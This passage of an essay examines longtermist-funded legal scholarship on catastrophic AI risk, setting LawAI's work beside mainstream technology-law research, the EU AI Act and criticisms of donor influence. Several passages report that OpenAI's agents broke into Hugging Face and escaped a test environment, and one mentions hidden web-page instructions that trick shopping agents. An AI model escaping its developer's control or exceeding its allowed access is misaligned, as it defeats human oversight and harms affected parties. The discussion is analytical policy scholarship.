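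A calculation with invented numbers shows the attraction of preparing now and licensing later. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, in which case a strict licensing system costing $10 billion would prevent $50 billion of harm. Adopting the system today would cost $10 billion for an expected benefit of $5 billion. If the government instead spends $200 million on preparation and adopts licensing only if the danger becomes clear, it gains 10% × ($50 billion − $10 billion) − $200 million, or $3.8 billion on average.

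A 2025 LawAI report proposes that the US government build "surge capacity", the ability to bring in technical experts during an AI-related national security crisis. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the main US government body for testing AI models, has a budget of only about $10 million a year by LawAI's estimate, too little to keep a specialist on staff for every possible emergency. But the government could decide beforehand whom to call and how to hire them, to avoid spending the first weeks of a crisis on paperwork. People on either side of the debate over licensing frontier models would have reason to support this.

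The strongest objection to radical optionality is that an option is worthless if nobody exercises it in time. The calculation above assumed that the government would always recognize the danger and act soon enough. If it did so in only one case out of 20, the expected gain would fall from $3.8 billion to zero. If AI is advancing quickly, as LawAI believes, a late response is more likely, because there may be little time between clear evidence of a danger and the harm itself. Developers may also be richer by then and better able to resist regulation. In the meantime, politicians who want to avoid a difficult vote can use flexibility as a reason to do nothing.

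Legislators could partly solve this by writing the stricter rules now and having them take effect automatically after a specified event, such as an AI agent escaping its developer's control. But they would have to define that event years in advance, and a poor definition would either keep the rules from taking effect when they were needed or trigger them after a minor accident.

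## How these questions differ from those of mainstream technology-law scholarship

LawAI spent much of 2025 advising on rules for the largest AI developers. Most scholars of technology law were writing about other subjects, such as the data that companies collect about customers and the software that judges consult before sentencing. Their field is larger and older than catastrophic-risk AI law. In 1996, more than 20 years before the Legal Priorities Project began, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published a framework for dealing with computer systems that discriminate unfairly.

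### What mainstream scholars study

Calo (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, mapped the subject for newcomers. He listed five main areas:

- justice and equity
- the use of force
- safety and certification
- privacy and power
- taxation and the displacement of workers

He also discussed problems that arise in all five, such as the government's shortage of technical experts and companies' use of trade secrets law to stop outsiders from examining their systems.

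Calo chose questions in nearly the opposite way from the Legal Priorities Project. He wrote that his criterion, if he had one, was "sustained attention by academics and policymakers", which would lower a question's priority under the ITN framework. Calo was not ranking problems, and he called his list idiosyncratic. But a list made this way reflects what scholars already discuss, so it is unlikely to include questions they have missed.

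Calo considered justice and equity perhaps the most developed area. His examples include a camera that warned a Taiwanese-American blogger that she was blinking when her eyes were open, and police "heat maps" of predicted crime, which led to disproportionate harassment of African Americans. He separates systems that work badly for some groups from systems that help make important decisions about people, because a government's decisions usually have to satisfy due process.

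The due process argument starts from the right of someone facing prison to know the case against them and answer it. Danielle Citron argued in 2008 that automated decisions endanger this right. In a 2016 Wisconsin case, *Loomis*, the court let a defendant review and dispute his risk score but not challenge the algorithm that produced it. If a flaw in the software raised such a score, the defendant could say it was wrong but would struggle to show why. Calo suggests identifying the purposes of a legal procedure, deciding which of them a machine can serve, and then testing the machine against those. Some functions, such as pardons, may not suit machines at all. Accuracy matters as well as openness, since sentencing people by rolling a die would be transparent and unbiased but still unfair.

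Privacy scholars have long argued about consent. Companies often justify collecting personal data on the grounds that the user clicked "agree". In a paper for the Privacy Law Scholars Conference (2026), Yafit Lev-Aretz argues that courts apply this idea inconsistently, letting one click justify the surveillance of millions of people but refusing to let those people sue together. She thinks that if the law can treat everyone's consent as the same to protect a company, it should also do so when users seek compensation. At the same conference, Woodrow Hartzog and Daniel Solove argued that applying contract law to privacy notices would be terrible for consumers.

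Other papers there dealt with consumer protection, platform liability and labor. Patrick Lin proposed laws against surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to set each customer's price. Megan Iorio and Tom McBrien studied how the Ninth Circuit interprets Section 230. Tammy Katsabian and Michal Masoubi-Steinberg argued that labor rights are hard to enforce on platforms because the platforms can see everything their workers do, while the workers see very little. Copyright scholars ask who owns machine-made works and whether developers may train models on copyrighted ones, a subject Calo mentions only in passing.

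### Kaminski on risk regulation

At the 2026 conference, Margot Kaminski of the University of Colorado spoke in a session called "Is AI Law Privacy Law?". The organizers asked in their description whether AI law was just data protection law "we kept putting off". Kaminski's best-known work on the subject is about the kind of law that governments have chosen for AI.

Risk regulation tries to reduce the chance of harm in advance, instead of compensating people afterwards. In Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, Kaminski explains that it seems to suit AI because the harms are widespread, their causes are hard to prove in court, and some have not happened yet. A researcher worried about catastrophe could give the same reasons. But risk regulation also brings what she calls "policy baggage", meaning problems already seen in other fields.

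In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, Kaminski (2023) says that risk regulation deals badly with harms that people dispute or cannot measure, and gives the public few ways to take part. Suppose an employer tests a hiring system and finds that it wrongly rejects 3% of qualified applicants, but 5% of those with disabilities. The employer records this in an impact assessment and decides that the risk is acceptable. Every applicant in the 5% has lost a chance at a job, and a rule that only requires an assessment gives them neither an explanation nor a remedy.

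Kaminski's *Regulating the Risks of AI* distinguishes at least four models of risk regulation, which differ in how they hold companies accountable. She thinks lawmakers have mostly chosen a light version. In a passage that the technology company Imbue quotes on its website, she says this version centers on impact assessments and companies' own efforts to reduce risk, largely without tort liability, individual rights, licensing or checks after release. She recommends that lawmakers consider conditional licensing, liability and design requirements.

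Weil and many of LawAI's researchers want some of the same tools as mainstream technology-law scholars. Both sides could support giving one agency the power to license AI systems, but they would disagree about what the agency should test for. They would also value individual rights differently, because a right to an explanation helps a rejected job applicant but does almost nothing to prevent a pandemic.

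### Calo on existential risk

Calo ended his map with a section on the "AI apocalypse". He did not think AI posed an existential threat in the foreseeable future. He argued that researchers had no path to a machine that matched human intelligence in every domain, and that such a machine would have no reason to seek domination unless someone programmed it to. He also doubted the thought experiment in which an AI destroys the Earth to make paperclips, because a system primitive enough to pursue one arbitrary goal was unlikely to be able to outwit all of humanity. He worried more about criminals or terrorists using AI, although he thought only a narrow path led from an attack to extinction.

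He accepted that even a remote chance of disaster deserved some attention. He mainly feared that too much attention would distract policymakers from harms AI was already causing and discourage investment in research on them.

The technical part of Calo's argument has held up poorly. He wrote in 2017 that nothing in the research literature pointed towards modeling the full intelligence of even a lower mammal. Nine years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They seem to have combined a narrow goal with considerable skill, the combination he doubted, on a small scale. The breach was still very far from an extinction event, and his argument about attention does not depend on how capable the machines are.

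### Six differences

| | Mainstream technology law | Catastrophic-risk AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Harm studied | Lost privacy, unfair decisions, manipulation, lost pay | Mass deaths, attacks on infrastructure, loss of control over AI |
| Who is harmed | Users, workers and defendants, often from disadvantaged groups | Potentially everyone, including future generations |
| Object regulated | Usually a particular use of data or software | Usually a model or its developer |
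| Time horizon | Mostly harms already happening | Mostly harms that more capable systems might cause |
| Main areas of law | Privacy, discrimination, consumer, labor and copyright law, due process, platform liability | Tort, administrative, constitutional and international law, EU rules on general-purpose models |
| Usual evidence | Complaints, court records, audits | Model tests, near misses, expert estimates |

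There are exceptions in every row. Calo's list includes autonomous weapons, for example, and LawAI has published on the concentration of presidential power.

The difference in evidence may be the hardest to overcome. Suppose a hiring system selects 200 of 1,000 men and 120 of 1,000 women with similar qualifications. Chance would very rarely produce a gap that large, so a lawyer can use it as evidence in court. Nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk in this way, which is why the experts in one of Weil's lawsuits could disagree by a factor of 100,000. Mainstream scholars do not always have data either. At the 2026 conference, Emily Tucker argued that democracy is impossible without shared privacy, a claim no audit could settle. But a scholar used to documented victims may reasonably ask for more than a forecast before supporting a restrictive law.

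The two fields can conflict directly over who is harmed. Public health officials greatly expanded wastewater monitoring during the Covid-19 pandemic. Natalie Ram and Jessica Roberts warned the conference that federal and state authorities could now use it to police conduct they disapprove of. Someone worried about engineered pandemics would see the same monitoring as a promising early warning system. Ram and Roberts call it an important public health tool and want safeguards against misuse, so a compromise is possible. But a researcher who counted only expected deaths could easily leave the safeguards out, since the people they protect are a small part of the total.

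### Two sets of duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act contains rules of both kinds. Some depend on what people use a system for. Software that sorts job applications counts as high-risk, as do many systems that grade students or decide who gets credit, because a mistake can seriously damage someone's life. The supplier must manage the risks, check the training data for bias, keep technical records and design the system so that a person can oversee it. An employer using hiring software must assign a competent person to oversee it and tell applicants that it is helping to decide about them.

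Other duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, normally those above the Act's compute threshold, however customers use them. A company could train a simple program on its own hiring records with a tiny fraction of that compute, and the program would be high-risk without being a general-purpose model. If a supplier built its hiring tool on a frontier model, both sets of duties would apply. The developer might test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the supplier would check whether the tool rejected too many women, but neither result could be inferred from the other.

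LawAI's EU team concentrates on this second set of duties, citing the potential for harm, the novelty of the technology and uncertainty about what the rules mean. These reasons sound much like importance and neglectedness. In October 2026, LawAI published a report on managing biological risks from general-purpose models under the Act. At the conference in May, Michael Sierra had asked whether the Act's regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out AI systems under official supervision, strengthen or dilute fundamental rights.

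The two concerns partly overlap in the Act. Its definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on fundamental rights, so discrimination that a model spread across the EU could in principle qualify. Privacy scholars would have good reason to study that part of the definition, and their work could help LawAI.

### Counting publications

A small count comparing 41 LawAI publications with 75 papers from the Privacy Law Scholars Conference gives a rough idea of how far apart the fields are. The LawAI publications are the 12 that the institute features in its 2025 report, 20 from August to November 2026, and nine that LawAI lists for January to May 2026, excluding three announcements. The conference papers are those in the eight main sessions in May 2026, excluding three discussion sessions and four short papers. Each item counts once, under its main subject, judged by its title and, where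 available, its summary.

| Main subject | LawAI | Conference |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, disclosure and misuse of advanced models | 13 | 0 |
| Legal duties and behavior of AI agents | 7 | 0 |
| Liability for harm caused by AI | 6 | 0 |
| AI governance between states or in China | 3 | 0 |
| AI in government, courts and other institutions | 7 | 10 |
| General AI regulation and federalism | 5 | 5 |
| Privacy and data protection | 0 | 28 |
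| Platforms, consumers and the power of technology companies | 0 | 11 |
| Children, sexual images and deepfakes | 0 | 9 |
| Surveillance, policing and prisons | 0 | 7 |
| Work | 0 | 3 |
| Other | 0 | 2 |
| *Total* | *41* | *75* |

Only two rows have entries on both sides, and the questions differ even in those. Under government and other institutions, LawAI published on hiring technical experts for an AI crisis and on whether the state might nationalize AI. One conference paper covers chatbot records as evidence in criminal cases, and another argues that federal disclosures about government AI often come too late for people to contest decisions about them.

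A privacy conference will have many papers on privacy, so its papers on AI make a better comparison. Of the 75 titles or summaries, 21 mention AI or language models, and none mentions an AI catastrophe or frontier models. The closest LawAI comes to the conference's main subject is *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, an article on regulating the misuse of AI. The two groups also do not seem to meet much, since nobody who wrote any of LawAI's 12 featured publications is on the conference's list of participants.

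Because the sample is small, the count is good evidence against a large overlap but only weak evidence against a small one. If 5% of the papers that such a conference attracts were about AI catastrophe, a program of 75 would include none only about 2% of the time. If the share were 1%, it would include none almost half the time. This calculation assumes that the program is a random sample of those papers, although the organizers choose them.

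The conference does not represent all of mainstream technology law, since no paper there was mainly about copyright. LawAI says it issued more than 30 publications in 2025, so the sample includes fewer than half of them. Some items were also hard to place. "Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?" is in the row for agents but could have gone in the first row without creating any overlap.

### Articles that cross between the fields

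In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, an article about catastrophe, Kolt (2024) thanks participants in the 2023 Privacy Law Scholars Conference and that year's Consumer Law Scholars Conference for their comments. He also thanks Matthijs Maas, Jonas Schuett, José Villalobos, Suzanne Van Arsdale and John Bliss, all of whom had worked or written with the Legal Priorities Project.

Kolt argues that leading AI companies are under pressure to outdo their competitors even if society is harmed, and are unlikely to pay for the social harm their systems cause. This gives regulators a strong reason to intervene, and the difficult part is designing rules for the most worrying risks. Mainstream scholars would find the argument familiar, because a company that leaks its customers' data seldom pays for all the damage either. Kolt extends the argument from everyday harms to black swans, which are rare events with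 enormous consequences and may never happen.

Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) argue in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that governments should regulate AI as a technology as well as in its particular uses. The risks they cover range from harm to vulnerable communities to extinction. One model might screen tenants, advise patients and find weaknesses in software. Housing, health and cybersecurity agencies would each examine the use in their own field, and perhaps none would examine the model itself. Arbel and colleagues complain that legal scholarship had offered little to the debate about regulating AI as a technology. That may have been fair at the time, but Calo's footnotes show how much scholars had already written about particular uses.

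Arbel and several other law professors also published a research agenda in Lawfare, *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety*. It proposes a new field of "AI safety law" that would focus on existential and systemic risks. Such an agenda makes it easier for young professors who have never heard of longtermism to start working on the subject.

Some of these authors have since moved closer to LawAI. In February 2026, LawAI listed Kolt's *Superintelligence and Law* and an article by Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib on how to tell one AI agent from another when assigning liability. The University of Alabama's repository credits Arbel and O'Keefe for the proceedings of the workshop on law-following AI. Articles that connected two fields may therefore look, a few years later, like early work in one of them.

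LawAI has also moved towards the mainstream. Alan Rozenshtein, writing as a visiting fellow, warned that AI could remove the human constraints on a president's power. O'Keefe and colleagues list questions for future research, including how citizens could use AI lawyers to defend themselves against government oppression, and how the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, limits regulation of the models that companies use internally. Both questions would have fitted into the conference program. They also ask which legal functions nobody should automate, a question close to one Calo asked in 2017.

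AI agents now give the fields a shared subject. The Regulatory Review presented O'Keefe's article on law-following AI together with several articles by scholars who had reached the subject from consumer law, agency law and computer science:

- Christina Lee studies developers that secretly influence the agents they sell. A developer might set up a shopping agent to favor stores that share revenue with it. Lee calls such developers "shadow principals" and would adapt the duty of loyalty to cover them.
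- Christoph Busch points out that EU consumer law relies on people reading information about products, which fails when an agent does the shopping. Instructions hidden in a web page could also trick the agent into buying the wrong thing.
- Deven Desai and Mark Riedl think computer science can solve most legal problems with agents better than new rules modeled on human agents. They want agents to explain their plans before acting, so that users can stop mistakes.

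Lee and O'Keefe worry about opposite failures of loyalty. Lee's example is a shopping agent that acts against its user's interests to benefit its developer, while O'Keefe's is an AI henchman so loyal to its user that it destroys evidence. A good law on agents would have to deal with both.

### Whether money or events brought them closer

The gap has narrowed in the study of agents and of government power, though the conference count suggests that it remains wide elsewhere. Part of the change came from events that scholars could notice without longtermist funding. Kaminski first dated her article August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, but Arbel and colleagues open theirs with AI's rapidly growing abilities and the attention it was getting from parliaments and the United Nations. Busch and Lee wrote about shopping agents because companies had begun to offer agents that could buy things.

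Grants seem to matter more for the direction scholars take once they are interested. The articles by scholars outside LawAI that The Regulatory Review describes concern purchases, loyalty, compensation and access to law, and none has catastrophe as its main theme. Kolt, who turned to catastrophe, had help from five people connected with the Legal Priorities Project. Mihailis Diamantis, a professor at the University of Iowa, wrote after LawAI's 2025 workshop that he was leaving with "paper ideas, collaborations, and future research agendas". LawAI printed his comment in its own report, so it is not a neutral sample, but it describes the effect the donors were paying for.

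The two explanations are hard to separate because the money often followed events. LawAI, for example, turned to AI when it expected progress to speed up. The Hugging Face breach is a cleaner test. The conference took place in May 2026, two months before OpenAI disclosed the breach, and several of the LawAI titles in the count appeared after the disclosure and are about rogue agents and hacking. The breach will be the better explanation if the next few conferences include papers by people with no connection to LawAI on agents that escape their developers' control, and the grants will be the better explanation if such papers keep coming mainly from LawAI's fellows and affiliates.

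### Who pays for mainstream scholarship

Mainstream scholars also have outside funders, including companies with a direct interest in the law they study. Calo disclosed that he co-directed a research lab whose funders included Microsoft and the Hewlett and MacArthur foundations. In the same article, he named Microsoft as one of seven companies whose AI capabilities seemed to vastly exceed everyone else's.

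Calo's conclusions were not especially convenient for Microsoft. He warned that dominant companies would prefer ethical standards to binding rules, because they could ignore the standards without penalty. He also reported experts' calls to remove barriers to outside scrutiny, including trade secrets law. But a funder can influence a lab without changing any of its conclusions, for example by funding some projects and not others. Readers cannot tell whether this happened with Calo's article or with LawAI's work.

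The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, sponsored drinks for junior scholars at the 2026 conference. Cook Medical sponsored a lunch, and the International Association of Privacy Professionals sponsored a reception. Sponsors like these probably have little effect on what professors write, because universities pay their salaries. LawAI's researchers depend much more on their donors.

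## Criticisms of longtermist-funded legal scholarship, and the replies

Critics of LawAI and its allies may object to longtermism as a basis for law, to philanthropic money in AI policy, or to the legal scholarship that the money pays for. Someone who rejects longtermism could still think O'Keefe is right about AI agents, and a longtermist could still dislike how few people fund the work.

John Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, describes a widespread backlash against longtermism and its donors, which grew after FTX collapsed. *Existential Advocacy* (Bliss 2024) cites Emily Frey and Noah Giansiracusa, who suggested in the Boston Globe that existential risk appeals to technology billionaires because it seems to call for their expertise. Bliss thought such critics generally had no view of the movement's lawyers. If he is right, arguments against the legal scholarship mostly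 have to be adapted from arguments about longtermism or its donors. Law professors may still have unpublished objections, since they often criticize each other's work in workshops rather than in print.

### The Verfassungsblog symposium

In August 2022, Verfassungsblog ran a symposium called "Longtermism and the Law". It grew out of a conference that the Legal Priorities Project and the University of Hamburg had organized that June. The Faculty Lounge's *Call for Proposals* (2021) encouraged authors to consult the project's research agenda. At least six of the 16 posts had an author who had worked for the project or helped write that agenda, so the symposium is a poor guide to what lawyers in general think of longtermism.

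Christoph Bublitz and Christoph Winter's *In Dubio Pro Futura* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) suggests that when the law allows several acceptable answers, courts should choose the one most favorable to humanity's future. For example, a statute might let an agency suspend "hazardous experiments" without making clear whether training an AI model is an experiment. A judge who could reasonably decide either way would choose the reading that was better for humanity in the long run. A skeptical judge might reply that nobody knows which reading that is, because the model could help cure diseases as well as cause a disaster.

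Daniel Bertram, who had written a chapter on climate change for the project's agenda, first asks whether the judge has the authority to decide. In *Extratemporal Jurisdiction* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he treats this as a question of jurisdiction and proposes that courts may rule on future events to preserve choice. His proposal is much narrower than Bublitz and Winter's rule. It would seem to let a judge suspend an experiment that could kill everyone, but not choose among several futures in which people survive and can decide for themselves.

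Oren Perez wrote about problems that take several generations to solve. A government may want to bind its successors to finishing the work, but doing so conflicts with each generation's freedom to make its own choices. For example, a constitutional ban on some kinds of AI, repealable only by a 90% vote, would restrain a reckless future government, but also voters who had good evidence that the technology had become safe. LawAI's advice that regulators review compute thresholds at fixed intervals largely avoids this problem, since later officials can change the thresholds.

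Some contributors connected the future with injustice today. Mark Eccleston-Turner argued that preparing for the next pandemic requires fixing deep inequalities in global health, and he expected the proposed pandemic treaty to fall far short. Abbie-Rose Hampton was concerned that scientists can now share a pathogen's genetic information without sending a physical sample, which threatens agreements that promise countries benefits in return for access to samples. Bertram and Perez came closest to being critics. They asked how far courts and governments may go on behalf of the future, which is a milder challenge than denying that the law should protect it.

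### Bliss's study of the movement's lawyers

Bliss spent three years studying lawyers and other legal advocates who work on existential risk. He interviewed 53 people at 18 organizations and observed 59 of the Legal Priorities Project's online meetings over five months in 2021 and 2022. He also attended more than 20 conferences and workshops.

Bliss found that the advocates chose their cause by ranking problems, whereas lawyers who work for social change usually start with a cause or community they already care about. The advocates then worked backwards from their goal. One internal plan went from protecting humanity's long-term potential back to everyday tasks such as getting to know policymakers. Before commenting on a planned United Nations declaration on future generations, the team debated at length whether its comments would change anything and what else it could do with the same hours.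 Bliss contrasts this with a 2008 study by Deborah Rhode, who found that only 14% of public interest law organizations used extensive formal processes to make decisions.

None of the people he met told him that the world was highly likely to end soon. Many disliked calling themselves longtermists, and some admitted that they felt little emotion about the billions of people they hoped to protect. One gave to charities that fight global poverty because "my heart is there".

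Bliss also wrote that they questioned their own assumptions far more than academics do. This is evidence against a criticism he attributes to Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who suggested in 2021 that the existential risk community is inhospitable to some counterarguments. One interviewee told him that anyone who proved AI safety was not a big risk "would be celebrated". But people who reach that conclusion may leave, so an observer at staff meetings would not meet them.

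Bliss was also close to the group he studied. The University of Denver funded the study, but he worked on it during a one-year residency at the Legal Priorities Project, which listed the article among its own research for 2022. He joined the project's discussions of strategy and invited participants to comment on a draft. LawAI's *Prof John Bliss* now lists him as a senior research affiliate. He writes that he generally agrees with the group about existential risk and that his good relationship with its members probably colors some of his interpretations. His article is good evidence of how these lawyers made decisions and what they believed about themselves, but weaker evidence that their habit of disagreeing leads them to the right answers.

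### Speaking for people who do not exist

Future people cannot complain about what a lawyer does on their behalf or hire someone else, as an ordinary client can. Bliss mentions the law professor Derrick Bell, who criticized civil rights lawyers for pursuing school integration when many Black families cared more about the quality of their children's education. Those families could at least object, and Bell could report what they wanted.

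Several of Bliss's interviewees doubted that they could "represent" future generations. Others answered that we know enough about what future people would want. They would want to survive, have their basic needs met and make their own choices, all of which extinction would prevent. One participant spoke of "internal accountability", meaning that the lawyers answer to their own moral reasoning and their commitment to having the most impact.

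Another interviewee thought that following the values of people alive today might be "almost irresponsible", because most people are biased against thinking about unlikely disasters and distant generations. This argument is risky for advocates to accept because it gives them a reason to discount the only people who can object. Some participants recognized this risk and worried that lawyers accountable only to future people might in practice be accountable to nobody, and could serve their own interests without noticing. As a check on themselves, they compared the cost of an event with a donation of about $5,000, which might save a child's life.

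The appeal to survival and choice works for extinction but gives little guidance on most of the questions these lawyers study. Strict liability for open models, for example, might make future people safer by discouraging developers from releasing such models, or worse off by limiting scientists' access to them, so both sides can appeal to keeping future people's options open. Lawyers have no special knowledge of what future people want on such questions and should argue the case on its merits, as most of LawAI's recent work does.

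The lawyers can also answer to institutions run by people alive today. In 2022, Congress passed a law that requires federal agencies to assess existential risk, so a lawyer who helps with that task is working on a question that elected legislators asked. Tyler John and William MacAskill have proposed citizens' panels with an explicit mandate to represent future generations. The panels would involve more people, but their members would still have to guess what future people want.

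Representing living clients can also create a conflict of interest. Suppose a laboratory leak makes a neighbor ill and she wants a quick settlement. A lawyer who hopes to prevent the next pandemic may prefer a public trial that sets a precedent. In an internal report, the Legal Priorities Project discussed this danger and said it wanted to avoid misrepresenting plaintiffs in the way some civil rights lawyers had. Its litigation team has since moved towards advising on legislation and regulation, which makes the conflict less likely.

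### Distant harms and present ones

One advocate told Bliss that legislators often respond to existential risk by asking how they can think about it with "so many crocodiles closer to the boat". Advocates also reported that some diplomats from the Global South resisted their proposals. The diplomats thought the proposals took attention from their people's existing problems, and they distrusted the richer countries where the ideas came from. Calo made a similar argument about AI in 2017.

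The critics are right that the estimates are speculative. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six, including one in ten from AI. According to Bliss, MacAskill's figure for all existential risk is probably below 1%. Both men are prominent longtermists, yet their estimates differ by a factor of more than 16. Winter replies that researchers should state their assumptions. That lets readers see this disagreement, but legislators still wouldn't know which number to use.

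A better reply is that some legal work is useful on almost any forecast. An incident-reporting rule that cost $20 million a year and prevented $50 million of ordinary damage from hacking and faulty software would be worth having even if the chance of extinction were zero. Bliss's interviewees made the related point that many of the same measures would help prevent disasters that humanity would survive, which are more likely than extinction. These arguments support reporting rules, emergency hiring and tests of government agents. They give much less support to Weil's punitive damages, which depend directly on the estimated chance of catastrophe, or to a strict licensing system that would cost billions.

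The incidents of 2026 weaken the charge that this scholarship is speculative. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, lawyers could study a real escape from a test environment instead of a thought experiment. But the breach is stronger evidence that agents can escape than that an escape could kill millions of people. It also does not answer Calo's concern about attention, because applicants whom hiring programs wrongly reject still need a remedy.

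### Whether a few donors set the questions

The Legal Priorities Project offered major donors and close collaborators a private version of its report on 2022, with confidential updates. It created its Summer Institute partly because an Open Philanthropy survey had found that in-person events were good at getting people involved. Funding for the institute became available only in late April, so staff organized it in a rush. These details show that donors could learn more about the project than the public could, and that a funder's research affected how it recruited people, but not that a donor ever dictated a legal conclusion.

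LawAI describes its research as independent and says it works with people across political lines. Even if each paper is independent, donors can still have a great deal of influence. A donor who believes AI is the greatest danger can fund researchers who already agree, without telling them what to write.

The project continued its turn to AI after FTX collapsed, even though it had probably lost its largest donor. The FTX Future Fund's money therefore cannot be the only reason for that choice. But the project's later known funders had similar priorities, so this does not show what the project would have studied without longtermist money.

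Disagreement among funded authors is better evidence of independence. Weil and Ramakrishnan both have ties to these donors, yet they disagree about strict liability and about how far to rely on lawsuits instead of regulators. However, both take catastrophic AI risk seriously, so their dispute is about the remedy.

Organizations in effective altruism have also offered prizes for the best criticism of the movement's conclusions. A prize pays for an essay, but a scholar needs several years to develop a serious alternative. It would be more convincing to offer a long grant to a law professor who thinks the danger is exaggerated, and to give the donor no right to review the results.

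### Fellowships and careers

A Kenyan member of the Legal Priorities Project ran an 11-week fellowship for about 60 law students in Nairobi. He told Bliss that some at first found longtermism "almost ridiculous" in a country with so much poverty, hunger and corruption. In a survey at the end, the fellows rated people in the far future as the group most deserving of concern. Several later took positions working on existential risk.

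A critic could say this teaches students to look away from the problems around them. The fellows may also have told the organizer what he hoped to hear, and there was apparently no comparison group. But adults may change their minds after 11 weeks of reading and argument, and universities exist partly to make that possible. The objection is stronger if students believe that a job or a grant depends on the conclusion they reach.

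Small sums can have an effect too. The project paid modest stipends to four student initiatives that ran reading groups at ITAM, the Mexican university where Winter taught. At least two organizers who had known little about longtermism later took paid work in effective altruism.

Every employer that recruits students influences their careers, and corporate law firms have far more money to do so. Effective altruists used to advise law students to take highly paid jobs and donate part of their salaries. A fellowship that offers public interest work instead gives students more choice. But a young lawyer who specializes in AI catastrophe may find that few other employers want that expertise, and will then depend on the same donors for the next job. Fellowships could reduce this risk by also teaching administrative law, tort law or EU regulation in enough depth to be useful elsewhere.

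### Research and advocacy

In his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, complained that lawyers assume that whatever favors their client is true, then try to persuade others of it. He wanted lawyers who worked on catastrophic risk to think more like scientists. Bliss believes the people he studied came close to this ideal. But they also worked backwards from a goal, which could lead them to look for law that supports it.

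Two projects under way in early 2023 already had conclusions in their titles. One was *States must mitigate existential risk under international law*, and the other had the subtitle *Existing legal requirements mandate safety in large language model development*. Legal scholars often put their thesis in the title, and the plan for the second project included a review of the downsides of such duties. Still, readers would have more reason to trust a research program that had also published a paper finding that the law did not require what its authors hoped.

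The roles have since become harder to separate. LawAI now offers consulting to governments, academics and industry, and in 2025 its services included drafting model legislation. This is normal for a policy institute, but the same people may help write a rule and later publish an analysis of it. Consulting for industry could add a conflict if a client would have to comply with the rule. LawAI could deal with both problems by disclosing in each publication whether its staff had advised anyone with a stake in the question.

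Policy work also changes how researchers talk about uncertainty. Several people told Bliss they played it down when speaking to officials, and one said, "you need to speak a different dialect with them." An official with ten minutes may need a short answer. But if researchers tell their colleagues that an estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 and don't tell the official, the official decides with worse information.

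LawAI can reply that its memo on the federal moratorium included fixes for the problems it found, which someone who only wanted to defeat the bill would have left out. It can also fairly reply that most legal scholarship argues for something, although a professor can usually change sides without losing a salary.

### Rules that may favor large companies

A critic could argue that rules for frontier models protect the companies that already build them. If a licensing system cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 0.1% for one that earns $20 billion. The smaller company might give up, leaving the larger one with less competition. The critic might add that in 2022 two of the Legal Priorities Project's five directors worked at OpenAI.

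This argument is weak against laws such as SB 53, which spares smaller developers its heavier duties, but much stronger against licensing and compulsory insurance. Weil's proposal would require developers to insure against enormous losses, and insurers would probably charge a new company with little money and no safety record more than an established one. If the danger is real, society may reasonably prefer fewer developers, but advocates of these rules should count the loss of competition as a drawback.

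Researchers close to the subject have considered market power. Sastry and colleagues warned that controls on compute could concentrate power. In the Verfassungsblog symposium, Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua argued that writers on antitrust had paid too little attention to compute, even though some companies in its supply chain may have substantial market power. They also thought EU competition law would remain effective under many of the paths AI development might take. Legislators could therefore use antitrust law to limit some of the harm that safety rules do to competition.

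Counting frontier developers before and after a law takes effect would not settle the dispute, because rising training costs also drive companies out. It would be more informative to check whether companies stop just below a legal threshold, or leave one jurisdiction while continuing to build similar models in another.

### Whether the work displaces other research

The small overlap between LawAI's publications and the privacy conference papers doesn't show displacement, which would mean that grants for catastrophic-risk AI law had reduced the amount of other legal research. Two fields can have little in common because one took researchers from the other, or because they recruited different people in the first place.

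A good test would compare applicants who narrowly won a fellowship with applicants who narrowly missed one, since the two groups should be similar. Suppose a researcher followed 100 of each for five years and found the following:

| Main subject after five years | Narrowly accepted | Narrowly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic AI risk | 40 | 10 |
| Privacy, discrimination or consumer protection | 12 | 20 |
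| Corporate practice and everything else | 48 | 70 |

In this invented example, the fellowship led 30 more people to work on catastrophic risk. Eight of them would otherwise have worked in mainstream technology law, and 22 in corporate practice or other work. The donors could fairly say that the fellowship mostly added people rather than diverting them from technology law, though privacy scholars could fairly complain about the eight. LawAI now receives enough fellowship applications for such a study, if it kept the applicants' scores and they agreed to take part.

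The evidence from the Legal Priorities Project is anecdotal and mixed. One participant in the 2022 Summer Institute continued research on algorithmic discrimination afterwards. A doctoral student at the Hamburg conference added some longtermist ideas to the thesis but did not fundamentally change course. One of Bliss's interviewees had previously worked on animal welfare. The clearest displacement was within the project itself, where work on AI crowded out research on climate change and on general legal protection for future generations.

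Longtermist-funded research probably takes little money or journal space from mainstream scholars. LawAI's budget is small compared with what universities spend on legal research, and longtermist donors might otherwise have given the money to another cause rather than to privacy law. If Fagan's estimates are right, law reviews have more places than articles. An article on AI catastrophe could still take one of the few places in a leading journal, which matters to a young professor who needs tenure.

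Legislators' attention is much scarcer. One of Bliss's interviewees said that elected officials have "no time" because people are constantly asking them for things. When a legislator's staff spend an hour with LawAI, they cannot spend it with a group that represents tenants or workers. California has nevertheless passed both SB 53 and a law on injuries from companion chatbots, so one subject does not always crowd out the other. To show displacement, a critic would need to find bills on present harms that a committee dropped or delayed because its staff were working on catastrophic risk.
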